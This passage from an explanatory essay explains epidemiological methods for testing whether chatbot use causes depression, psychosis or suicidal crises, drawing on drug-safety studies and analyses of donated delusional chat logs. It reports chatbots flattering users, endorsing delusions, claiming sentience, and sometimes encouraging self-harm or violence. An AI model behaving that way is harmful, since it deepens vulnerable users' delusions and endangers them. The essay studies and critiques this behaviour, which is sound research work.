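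Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of returning and uses it to adjust the main results. The model works best when it includes a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific is a reasonable candidate, and it strongly predicted who came back. But the researchers acknowledge that no such model can recover what happened to the people who left. The emulated trial of AI and depression kept an even smaller share of its participants, 16.3%, so the same doubt applies to its null result. Researchers could do much better in countries where they can link survey answers to hospital and death records, because people who stop answering surveys still appear in those records.

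### Two checks for hidden differences

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so if an analysis finds an effect, something is wrong with the analysis. Jackson and colleagues (2006) used this idea to examine claims that flu shots greatly reduced deaths among older Americans. They found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them. Healthier people had been more likely to get the shot.

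Researchers could easily do something similar in a survey about AI by asking participants whether they were treated for depression in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Suppose that daily AI users in 2025 had 1.3 times the odds of having received such treatment. Their chatbot use cannot have caused it, so the similar excess of current depression would probably reflect the kind of people who use AI daily. In the Reddit study, researchers could move every Replika user's starting date back by six months and rerun the analysis using only posts from before the real date. An "effect" at the false date would show that the groups were already diverging.

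Finding no difference on the control is reassuring only if the bias that worries the researchers would also affect the control. Treatment in 2021 would show long-standing illness, but not a breakup that led someone to try a chatbot in 2025.

The E-value, introduced by VanderWeele and Ding in 2017, shows how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, it is:

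E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The odds ratio of 1.29 from the one-time survey corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2), or about 1.7. To explain the whole association, a single unrecorded factor tied equally strongly to daily AI use and depression would need a risk ratio of at least 1.7 with each. A factor with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the E-value is about 1.45.

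These requirements are easy to meet. Suppose that people who have been depressed before are four times as likely as others to be depressed now. If 31% of daily AI users had such a history, compared with 20% of other people, that alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.2. Smoking, by contrast, multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten, which gives an E-value of nearly 20, and nobody has found a hidden factor anywhere near that strong. However, a low E-value does not prove that a hidden factor exists, and a high one does not rule out reverse causation or bias from dropout.

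### Averages can hide a small group at risk

The emulated trial found no average effect on depression, but a chatbot could seriously harm a few people while leaving most unaffected. If frequent use pushed one person in 1,000 from good health into severe depression, adding 15 points to that person's PHQ-9 score, the average among frequent users would rise by 0.015 points, well below the 0.59-point upper limit of the study's confidence interval. Even if nearly 4% of frequent users had a 15-point increase, the average increase would still be within the interval. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

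They looked for groups in which the effect differed, using a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which repeatedly splits participants by their recorded characteristics and estimates the effect in each group. They found no significant variation (p = 0.81). But the study had only about 470 frequent users, assuming they returned for follow-up as often as others did. On average, a sample of that size would include fewer than one person from a group that makes up one in 1,000. The method also cannot separate vulnerable people from others unless the survey recorded what makes them vulnerable, such as an earlier manic episode or a parent with schizophrenia.

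Benefits to some users can also cancel out harm to others in the overall result. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. But students who used AI to search for information or to translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. The survey cannot show what caused these differences.

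Psychosis is too rare for a study of this size to detect an effect on it, and the PHQ-9 has no questions about delusions or mania. A team could use the same design to study vulnerable people by recruiting them through, for instance, clinics for people at high risk of psychosis, and giving every participant a questionnaire about unusual beliefs.

These studies measured how people used chatbots but did not examine the chatbots' replies, and a larger or better-chosen sample would not fill that gap. The US surveys asked how often people used AI. The Reddit study recorded whether people had posted about Replika, and the Character.AI study asked how much time people spent with the chatbots and how much they confided in them. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models between their two surveys.

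Two participants who used a chatbot equally often would therefore count as equally exposed, even if one was told to see a doctor and the other was told she was a prophet. Asking people whether their chatbot had agreed with their false beliefs would not help much, since people with delusions do not regard them as false. Researchers would need the conversations themselves to study validation with this kind of design.

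## Comparing people with themselves, as drug safety studies do

Matching and weighting can balance only the differences that researchers have recorded. Drug safety researchers avoid part of this problem by comparing each patient with the same patient at other times. A woman has the same genes, parents and childhood in June as in March, so they can't explain why she became ill in June and not March. Epidemiologists call these self-controlled designs. *Self controlled case series methods* (Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker, 2016) describes the key question as "when?" rather than "who?"

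A self-controlled study of chatbots would test whether people's crises tend to come in the weeks when they use a chatbot heavily. Nobody seems to have published one. The most useful models are two studies of methylphenidate, the stimulant Ms. A was taking when she came to believe she could reach her dead brother.

### Methylphenidate and psychosis in Hong Kong

Methylphenidate is the most common drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It raises levels of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to psychotic symptoms. By July 2015, the British drug regulator had received 105 reports of hallucinations or psychosis in people taking it. Such reports cannot show whether the drug caused these symptoms, because the behavior that leads a doctor to prescribe it may also be an early sign of psychosis.

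*Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations* (Man, Coghill and colleagues, 2016) searched Hong Kong's public hospital records for patients aged 6 to 19 who had received methylphenidate. Of 20,586 patients, 103 had a first psychotic event during the study. The researchers analyzed only these 103, followed for an average of ten years, including about two years on the drug. After adjustment for age and season, the rate of psychotic events during treatment was 1.02 times the rate at other times (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.97).

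Man and colleagues separately analyzed the 90 days before each patient's first prescription. The rate of psychosis in that period was 4.64 times the baseline rate (2.17 to 9.92), although the patients had not yet taken the drug. The researchers suggest that worsening behavior brought children to a psychiatrist, who both noticed the psychosis and prescribed methylphenidate.

That early peak could explain many of the alarming reports. A child who was psychotic shortly before treatment may well become psychotic again during it, and the doctor may then blame the drug. The peak could also explain the result of a Canadian study of young people whose parents had severe mental illness. Those who had taken stimulants had 4.41 times the odds of psychotic symptoms, but the study did not establish whether the drug or the symptoms came first.

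The Hong Kong result does not prove that the drug is safe, since the confidence interval includes almost a doubling of the rate. Randomized trials also give some reason to doubt its safety. In 49 trials of various ADHD drugs, 11 people taking a drug developed psychosis or mania, compared with none taking a placebo. Only four of the 11 were taking methylphenidate, all through a skin patch.

### Suicide attempts before the first prescription

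*Association of Risk of Suicide Attempts With Methylphenidate Treatment* (Man, Coghill and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to 25,629 people aged 6 to 25, of whom 154 had a first recorded suicide attempt. This time the researchers separated the first 90 days of treatment from the rest.

| Period | Rate of suicide attempts relative to baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 90 days before the first prescription | 6.55 (3.37 to 12.72) |
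| First 90 days of treatment | 3.91 (1.62 to 9.42) |
| Later treatment | 1.35 (0.77 to 2.38) |

The first row shows that the rate was highest before treatment began. This makes it much less likely that starting methylphenidate makes young people suicidal for about three months, as the other rows alone would suggest. The rate in the first 90 days of treatment was 0.78 times the rate in the 90 days before (0.26 to 2.35). Man and colleagues think that emerging psychiatric symptoms led people to see a doctor, who then started treatment. They conclude that their results do not support a causal link.

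The conclusion is reasonable, but the direct comparison works only if the rate would have stayed at its peak without the drug, and many crises pass. If it would instead have fallen to twice the baseline, then a rate of 3.91 times the baseline would mean that the drug had nearly doubled it. Nobody observed these patients without the drug during those 90 days, so comparing them with themselves does not fully show what would have happened without it.

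### Why fixed traits cancel out

Both studies used the self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995 to study vaccine side effects. Researchers choose an observation period for each person who had the event, mark the days that person was exposed, and check whether the event fell on one of them. Researchers can leave out people who never had the event, because those people have no event date to compare with their exposure.

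Schultze, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators*, set out the underlying model. Each person *i* has a personal rate of events, φᵢ, which reflects genes, upbringing and everything else that stays the same. Exposure multiplies this rate by a rate ratio *R*:

rate on unexposed days = φᵢ

rate on exposed days = φᵢ × R

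Now take someone who had one crisis during *e* exposed days and *u* unexposed days. Researchers treat it as given that the crisis happened, and calculate how likely it was to fall on an exposed day:

P(exposed day) = (e × φᵢ × R) / (e × φᵢ × R + u × φᵢ) = eR / (eR + u)

The personal rate φᵢ appears in every term, so it cancels. This probability is therefore the same for someone with ten times the usual risk of psychosis as for anyone else with the same numbers of exposed and unexposed days. Statisticians call this step conditioning on each person's total number of events.

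A study can also distinguish several kinds of period, such as the weeks before exposure, the exposure itself and each year of age. If period *j* lasts *tⱼ* days and has a rate ratio of *Rⱼ*, the probability that an event falls in it is:

P(period j) = tⱼRⱼ / Σ tₖRₖ

The sum covers all of the person's periods, and the baseline period has a rate ratio of 1. Researchers multiply these probabilities for all the events in the study to get the likelihood, then find the rate ratios that maximize it. *Use of Fixed Effects Models to Analyze Self-Controlled Case Series Data* gives the general form of this formula.

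Removing fixed differences between people can change a result. Petersen and colleagues describe a study of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients who also took a common type of stomach medicine had 30% more heart attacks than those who did not. They also had more deaths from causes unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, which suggests they were sicker to begin with. When the researchers compared periods within the same patients, they found no increase in heart attacks (rate ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.01).

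### Twenty invented chatbot users

In a hypothetical study, researchers observe 20 people for 365 days each. Each person has one crisis and 30 consecutive days of heavy chatbot use. Six crises happen during heavy use, four in the 30 days before it, and ten in the other 305 days.

If the researchers ignore the earlier 30 days, they compare six crises in 30 days per person with 14 crises in 335 days:

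(6 / 30) ÷ (14 / 335) = 4.8

The results change if researchers treat the 30 days before heavy use as a separate period, which epidemiologists call a pre-exposure window. Without that separation, the results look like strong evidence that heavy use is dangerous.

| Period | Days per person | Crises | Crises per 1,000 person-days | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 30 | 6 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
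| 30 days before heavy use | 30 | 4 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| All other days | 305 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |

The ratio for heavy use rises from 4.8 to 6.1, because the four earlier crises no longer inflate the baseline. But the rate had already reached 4.1 times the baseline before heavy use began, so most of the rise came before it. The rate during heavy use was only 1.5 times the rate in the 30 days before, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.3.

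Whether 6.1 or 1.5 is the better estimate depends on why those four crises came first. The crises may have led to the heavy use, for instance because people came home from the hospital and spent a month asking a chatbot what had happened to them. If so, those four crises are not evidence about the risk of the people who fell ill later, so it is right to set them apart, and 6.1 is the better estimate.

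Alternatively, sleeplessness or an emerging illness may have led to both the crises and the heavy use. People would then have already been at about four times their usual risk when they started using the chatbot heavily, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole ratio of 6.1 to the chatbot. The ratio of 1.5 would be closer to the truth, though it could still be too high if the illness was getting worse anyway, or too low if it was about to pass.

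Researchers could look at what happened to each of the four people, since heavy use that began after a hospital stay fits the first explanation better. They could also divide time into shorter periods. Petersen and colleagues describe a study by Smeeth and colleagues in which heart attacks and strokes were most common in the first week after an infection and became less common over about three months. If heavy chatbot use has a short-term effect, crises should likewise become more common soon after it starts and less common after it ends. If the rate of crises rises steadily from several weeks before heavy use, with no change in that trend when heavy use starts, that would suggest the illness is driving the use.

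### Looking back from the crisis

The case-crossover design, a related method, works backward from the event. Researchers compare a person's exposure just before the event with the same person's exposure in one or more earlier periods (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Core Concepts*). One study of the antibiotic clarithromycin compared the 14 days before a heart attack with 100 earlier periods of the same length.

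With a single earlier period, the calculation is simple:

odds ratio = people exposed only just before the event ÷ people exposed only in the earlier period

Suppose researchers study 100 people who had a crisis. Of these, 24 used a chatbot heavily in the two weeks before the crisis but not in an earlier two-week period, and 12 used one heavily only in the earlier period. The odds ratio is 24/12, or 2. The other 64 people do not affect the result because they used a chatbot heavily in both periods or in neither.

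This design works better than a case series for studying suicide and crises that permanently change how someone uses chatbots, because it uses no data from after the event.

However, trends in exposure can bias this comparison. Suppose chatbots are harmless, but 10% of people use them heavily in the weeks before their crisis, compared with 8% four months earlier, only because chatbots have become more popular. If people's use in one period were unrelated to their use in the other, the odds ratio would be about 1.3 instead of 1. People who take up a chatbot and then use it heavily every day cause a similar bias, because they can be exposed just before the crisis and unexposed earlier, but never the reverse.

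In a case-time-control design, researchers estimate the general trend in chatbot use from people who had no crisis and divide it out. This works only if use would have grown equally fast in people with and without a crisis. Reverse causation can distort this design too, because if an emerging illness drives people to chatbots, use will grow faster among those heading for a crisis and the correction will be too small.

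Chatbots also probably affect some people much more than others. *A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design* (2020) notes that one set of conditions for interpreting the result causally requires the effect to be the same for everyone, which is rarely realistic.

Researchers often use self-controlled designs where they do not fit. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* reviewed 107 articles and found that only 34 of 55 case series and 31 of 53 case-crossover studies met all the key assumptions. Étiévant et al. worked out formal conditions under which a case series has a causal interpretation, and found that researchers often cannot test these conditions with the data they have.

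### When a crisis changes later chatbot use

A standard case series assumes that the event does not affect later exposure, but a mental health crisis could easily affect chatbot use. A hospital may take away a patient's phone, or a family may cancel the account. Some people may have a crisis before they ever use a chatbot heavily. If they are then kept away from chatbots, they will never appear in the data as heavy users, so the study will miss crises from unexposed periods and its rate ratio will be too high. If people instead turn to a chatbot after a crisis, as in one explanation of the invented example, the ratio will be too low.

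A pre-exposure window can correct for a brief change in use but not a lasting one. Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures*, found this problem in French data on COVID-19 vaccination and hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). People who had just had a stroke tended to put off vaccination or skip it. With no pre-exposure window, the vaccine appeared to raise the rate of strokes. The estimate fell as the researchers widened the window, and when they excluded all the time before vaccination, the vaccine appeared to prevent strokes. The apparent harm and the apparent protection were both statistically significant. Bots and colleagues add that a window can itself create bias when people delay an exposure only briefly within a long study.

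The French team used a method that disregards any exposure after the event. It requires the length of each risk period to be known when the period begins, as with the 14 days after a vaccine dose. The length of a period of heavy chatbot use isn't known in advance, because going to the hospital may end it. Researchers could instead define exposure as the 30 days after someone's first night of heavy use, whatever the person does next. Anyone who stopped after a week would still count as exposed for about three more weeks, which would probably make the estimated effect smaller.

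Suicide causes a further problem because a standard case series continues to observe people after the event, which is impossible after a suicide. In the French data, 927 of the 2,894 people who had a stroke died during the 96-day study, half of them within about four days. Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie and colleagues recommend counting these people's observation time up to the planned end of the study, since they could have lived that long without the stroke. Petersen and colleagues describe a simpler solution for a single exposure of fixed length, which is to begin each person's observation when the exposure starts and end it on the planned date.

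Both solutions have a serious drawback for research on chatbots. They discard either the time before heavy use or any heavy use that follows a crisis, so researchers cannot count the crises that came just before heavy use. That count changed the interpretation of the methylphenidate results. A team could keep that count by using a standard case series for crises that people survive and a case-crossover study for suicides.

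### Sleep loss and drug use change over time

Comparing people with themselves cancels out fixed traits, but not sleep, drug use or stress, which can change within days. A man who takes cocaine for a week may sleep little, talk to a chatbot all night and become manic. A self-controlled case series would count his crisis as one that occurred during heavy chatbot use, even if the chatbot made no difference.

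If researchers know when these things happened, they can compare each person's heavy use with their lighter use during equally sleepless weeks. This takes a lot of data, and a harder problem is that chatbot use can itself cause sleep loss. Morrin and colleagues found that 15.7% of the 185 reports from the support group mentioned sleep loss. If people lose sleep because they stay up with a chatbot, adjusting for sleep removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. To estimate the total effect of chatbot use, researchers should adjust only for sleep loss that began before the heavy use. They have more reason to adjust for all sleep loss if they want to estimate the effect of the replies alone.

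An active comparator can help when nobody recorded the confounding factor. Schultze and colleagues describe research on whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. People take antibiotics for infections, which can also cause uveitis. In the first month after a prescription, the rate of uveitis was 1.13 times the baseline for fluoroquinolones and 1.16 times for cephalosporins, another group of antibiotics. The ratio of the two is 0.97, so the infections probably explain the small increase.

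For chatbots, the comparator could be nights spent on video games or streaming. If crises were just as common during weeks of heavy gaming as during weeks of heavy chatbot use, then lost sleep or an emerging illness would be a better explanation than anything the chatbot wrote. A comparator can distort the result, however, if it has its own effect on the outcome. In another study that Schultze and colleagues reanalyzed, a diabetes drug raised the rate of fractures by a factor of 1.50, but comparing it with a second diabetes drug gave a ratio of 2.14, because patients had fewer fractures while taking the second drug. Gaming may likewise affect mental health, so researchers should publish the separate rate ratios for chatbot use and gaming as well as the comparison.

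### Illnesses with no clear first day

Self-controlled designs need an accurate date for the event. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* advises against using them for illnesses that develop slowly or for long exposures, and AI-associated delusions can involve both.

Suppose a woman becomes convinced on May 1 that her neighbors are watching her. On May 8 she starts asking a chatbot about them for hours a day, and on May 25 she goes to the hospital. Her medical record gives May 25 as the date of her psychosis, so a case series would place it during heavy use, although the delusion began a week before the heavy use did. A pre-exposure window would not reveal the mistake, because her record shows no crisis before May 8.

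Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing events that begin abruptly. A suicide attempt has a date, and a manic episode often has a fairly clear beginning. For psychosis, they could ask patients and relatives when the first fixed belief appeared, and have raters settle on a date without knowing when heavy chatbot use began. They should not date the first delusion from chat logs alone. A delusion can appear in the logs only on days when the person uses the chatbot, so first delusions would appear to cluster in periods of heavy use even if chatbots had no effect.

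Long exposure is a problem because the method needs unexposed time for comparison. In the 64 support-group reports that gave a duration, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. Someone who used a chatbot equally heavily every day of the study would add almost nothing to a case series. Researchers would therefore have to study bursts of unusually heavy use rather than chatbot use in general.

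These designs could still miss a harm that builds up slowly. If a year of daily conversation isolates a man from his friends, his risk may stay high even in the weeks when he uses the chatbot less. A case series would count those weeks as unexposed and underestimate the effect. A ratio close to 1 would be evidence against a sudden, short-lived effect of heavy use, but much weaker evidence against gradual harm.

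### Four weeks with a therapy chatbot

Companies sometimes publish a simpler comparison, in which users fill in the same questionnaire before and after using an app. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the New York company Slingshot AI. It covers 1,284 people who answered questions after their first session and again in the fourth week.

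On average, users reported sleeping better, being more satisfied with their lives and relationships, and leaving home on more days. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. The researchers also checked for a possible harm by asking people how strongly they agreed that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average answer was 2.19 at the start and 2.18 in the fourth week, on a scale from 1 to 4.

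Like a case series, the study removes fixed differences between people, but it lacks a case series' other protections. It took only one measurement before most of the exposure, so it cannot show whether people were already improving. The methylphenidate studies show how much an existing trend can matter, since the rate of suicide attempts was falling from a peak that came before treatment. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery and regression to the mean could explain the improvement. They could have checked by asking new users the same questions several times before giving them access to the app.

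A case series includes everyone with a recorded event, but this study included only people who completed the questionnaire in the fourth week. A user who became manic in the second week and went to the hospital would probably not be among them. The participants were also more active than a random sample of Ash users.

The result for grandiosity is only weak evidence of safety. It comes from a single question that does not separate ordinary confidence from delusion. An unchanged average could also hide harm to a few people, as it could in the emulated trial of AI and depression. If 15 of the 1,284 people had gone from the lowest answer to the highest, the average would have risen by only 0.035 points. The study would also miss any change during the first session, because the first questionnaire came after it.

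Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, another received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed funding or payment from several organizations, including Slingshot and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to want an independent study, though the lack of a control group would limit the conclusions no matter who did the work. An independent ethics board judged the study exempt under the Common Rule's provision for research on data that do not identify people. Users had agreed when they joined that their data could be used for research.

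### The data a chatbot study would need

A proper self-controlled study would need dated records of both crises and chatbot use.

| Data | What researchers should collect | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | Every psychiatric emergency, admission and suicide in a region, with its date | Doctors may notice or report a crisis more often if a chatbot seems to be involved |
| Chatbot use | Times of use on all of a person's chatbots, from a year before the crisis until a planned end date | The record must include periods of lighter use and the weeks before heavy use |
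| Changing risks | Dates of prescriptions, drug use, bereavements and sleep loss | These factors do not cancel out |
| Comparison activity | Times of late-night gaming or streaming | Crises around these periods show the effect of being awake or unwell |
| People who were never heavy users | Dates of their crises | They help researchers estimate the effects of age and season |

Hospitals hold the first kind of data and technology companies hold much of the second, so someone would have to link the two or ask patients to donate their chat logs. The ethical problems are manageable. The Hong Kong psychosis study had approval from a local ethics board and used anonymized records. Linking chat logs to medical records would be more sensitive, but researchers could do the main analysis without the conversations, using only the times of use.

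If each person had 30 days of heavy use in a year, the study would need only about 160 people with a crisis for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, by the usual formula for these studies. Man and colleagues needed 76 because their patients spent a larger share of the time exposed. Researchers would need more people to distinguish the crisis rate during heavy use from the rate in the 30 days before. To detect a ratio of 1.5 between those rates, they would need about 190 crises within the 60 days, or nearly 400 people if half of all crises fell there, as in the invented example.

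At the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues, a region with a million adults would have about 266 first episodes of psychosis a year. If one in five of those people had used a chatbot heavily for a month, there would be about 160 usable cases in three years. Researchers would need chatbot records from the roughly 800 people who became ill in that time. To detect an effect of the same size by comparing heavy users with similar non-users, they would have to follow about 176,000 people for a year.

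Relying on donated logs would bring back ascertainment bias. If patients whose crisis came during heavy use were twice as likely to donate their logs as other patients, the study would find twice the rate of crises during heavy use even if chatbots were harmless. Researchers should therefore ask every patient for logs in the same way, without mentioning a suspected connection, and report how many refused. Where the law allows it, linking the records of all patients would avoid this bias.

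Records of when someone used a chatbot can show only whether crises cluster around heavy use. To study the effect of validation, researchers would also need the text of the replies. They could then compare the days after a chatbot affirmed someone's false belief with the days after it challenged the same belief. Even within one person, though, messages written with the most conviction may get the most agreeable replies, so a worsening illness could still explain both the validation and the crisis.

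## Nineteen donated chat logs analyzed message by message

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Several of the same researchers then used these logs to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influence each other. The logs are far more detailed than survey answers or clinical notes, but all 19 users showed signs of delusions, and neither study includes anyone who talked to a chatbot in a similar way and stayed well.

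### Who donated their logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, volunteers could upload their conversations through an online survey approved by an ethics board. The Human Line Project, the support group that also collected the reports from the web form, passed on more logs with their owners' consent. Journalists referred some participants after looking into their stories. SPIRALS, the Stanford project that recruits for this research, asks on its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?", so someone whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea has little reason to answer.

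The researchers left out eight logs in languages other than English, logs in formats they could not easily read, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. The last exclusion makes sense in a study that describes delusional conversations, but it also removed the closest thing the team had to a comparison group.

Around half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, and around half discussed whether the AI was sentient. The chatbot's faulty explanation of physics led one user to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and they decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The model was GPT-4o for 81% of the messages where the researchers could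 identify it.

### What the messages contained

After reading logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match.

To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three team members rated each message, and their majority rating matched the model's label 77.9% of the time. The table shows the results of this check and the main frequencies, which are averaged across participants so that the heaviest users do not dominate.

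| What the message contained | Average share of the sender's messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot raises themes such as awakening or cosmic consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
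| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, since the raters confirmed fewer than a third of the flagged messages. They confirmed a larger share for the two delusion codes, but the check was small. Eight out of 12 is compatible with a true share from about 35% to 90%.

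Under the codebook, a message is labeled delusional if it appears to express genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Because the label describes what someone wrote, even a correct one may not show how firmly they believed it.

The frequencies alone cannot show that praise made anyone ill. Chatbots also praise many people who ask for help with a cover letter, and this study does not show whether 65% is unusual. Moore and colleagues say that several of their codes also fit ordinary conversations and that the codes should not be used to tell delusional logs from others.

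The researchers took more care with messages about suicide, checking by hand every one that the model flagged and confirming 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The figures for encouragement are less reliable, because raters confirmed only three of ten messages flagged as encouraging self-harm and three of ten flagged as encouraging violence. Only two participants had sent five or more violent messages, so the results for violence largely describe how chatbots replied to two people.

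Moore and colleagues also found that a message expressing romantic interest was followed by more than twice as much further conversation as other messages at the same relative position. This comparison mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, because a message at the halfway point, for example, always has as many messages after it as before it. The researchers acknowledge that romance might prolong a conversation, or that people might become romantic only after talking for hours.

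### Granger causality

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Some of that difference must arise because romantic messages are concentrated in certain conversations, where each side's messages will predict the other's regardless of who is leading.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the user's contribution to delusions from the chatbot's. They used the idea of Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the second series beyond what the second's own past provides. Here, the test is whether the chatbot's earlier messages help predict whether the user's next message will be delusional, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account.

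Granger causality is weaker than ordinary causation. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain because it improves a forecast that already accounts for yesterday's rainfall, but breaking the barometer would not stop the rain.

### A hidden influence that fades

The team used a yes-or-no label for each message, showing whether its sender had endorsed a delusion. In their model, each delusional message adds to a hidden influence on later messages, and that influence fades with every turn. There are four pathways:

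- from the chatbot to the user
- from the user to the chatbot
- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to the chatbot's later ones

For each pathway, the researchers update the hidden influence *z* at every turn:

new z = e^−λ × (old z + d)

Here *d* is 1 if the sender's latest message was delusional and 0 if not. The influence fades at decay rate λ, with a half-life of 0.693/λ turns. The influence of several delusional messages in quick succession adds up, because some remains from the first when the next arrives.

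The hidden influences then change the chance that the next message is delusional:

log-odds for the user's next message = baseline + β₁ × (z from the chatbot) + β₂ × (z from the user)

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each β is the strength of one pathway. A matching equation, with its own baseline and strengths, describes the chatbot's messages. Baselines and strengths can differ from person to person, so the researchers report averages.

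| Pathway | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Strength at the next message | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

The fourth column can be calculated from the first two columns of numbers, because an influence fades for one turn before it affects anything. Users influenced chatbots more strongly at first, but the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer. Both half-lives are under one turn, though, so even the longer influence lasted a few messages rather than days or weeks.

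The estimate for the user's influence on the chatbot is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, −3.16 to 8.31, includes zero, although Mehta and colleagues describe all four pathways as statistically significant. The estimate for the chatbot's influence on the user is much more precise, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.55.

### From log-odds to probabilities

For an average user in a conversation with no delusional messages so far, the baseline log-odds are −2.87, which means a 5.4% chance that the user's next message is delusional. If the chatbot now endorses a delusion once, the log-odds are 0.53 higher by the time the user replies, which raises the chance to 8.8%. If nothing else changes, the chance falls to 6.6% for the user's following message and 5.9% for the one after that.

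Repeated validation has a larger effect. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, its direct influence on the user would level off at about 0.92 log-odds, and the chance of a delusional message from the user would reach 12.4%. The user's own delusional messages would then make further ones more likely.

The chatbots' influence on themselves builds up much further. A long run of delusional replies would raise the chance of another from 7.2% to about 81%. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot normally takes its earlier replies in a conversation into account when it writes the next one. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it resists a deluded user's first message. This advice is sensible whatever the size of the effect on users.

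To test whether chatbots influence users at all, the researchers removed that pathway and fitted the model again. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference between the log-likelihoods, a measure of how well each version fits the data:

2 × (−128,601.92 − (−130,105.75)) = 3,007.66

The full model has three extra parameters, so any value above about 7.8 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result is hundreds of times larger, partly because there are so many messages. Across about 181,000 user messages, the full model gave each message's actual label a probability only about 0.8% higher, on average, than the smaller model did. The test is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but it does not show that they help much or that they change what the user believes.

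### An illness that drives both sides

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore says a chatbot's enthusiasm can destabilize "a user who is primed for delusion". If so, whatever primed the user could also explain much of the pattern in the logs. Someone who is becoming manic will write stranger messages as the night goes on, and a chatbot that picks up their tone will write stranger replies. Each side's messages would then help predict the other's, even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on the user.

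An invented example shows how strong this false signal can be. In half of a man's conversations he is becoming manic, and 50% of his messages and 80% of the chatbot's are delusional. In the other half he is well, and 2% of his messages and 5% of the chatbot's are delusional. The chatbot responds to his general state, and its replies have no effect on him.

If his last message was not delusional, his next message has a 45% chance of being delusional after a delusional reply from the chatbot, compared with 7% after a reply that was not delusional. The reply helps predict his next message only because it is evidence of whether he is manic. Knowing more of his earlier messages would shrink the gap, but would not close it as long as the chatbot's replies contained extra clues to his state.

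Labeling mistakes make this worse. A user may hint at a belief too vaguely for the labeling model to flag, and the chatbot may restate it plainly. The data would then show the chatbot endorsing the delusion first, although the user already held it.

How the researchers assembled the logs could have a similar effect. ChatGPT lets users request a different reply, and its exported files store the alternatives as branches. The researchers had to choose one, normally the branch the user was on at the end. A user who rejected two skeptical replies and continued from a flattering third would appear in the analysis as someone whose chatbot had simply flattered them.

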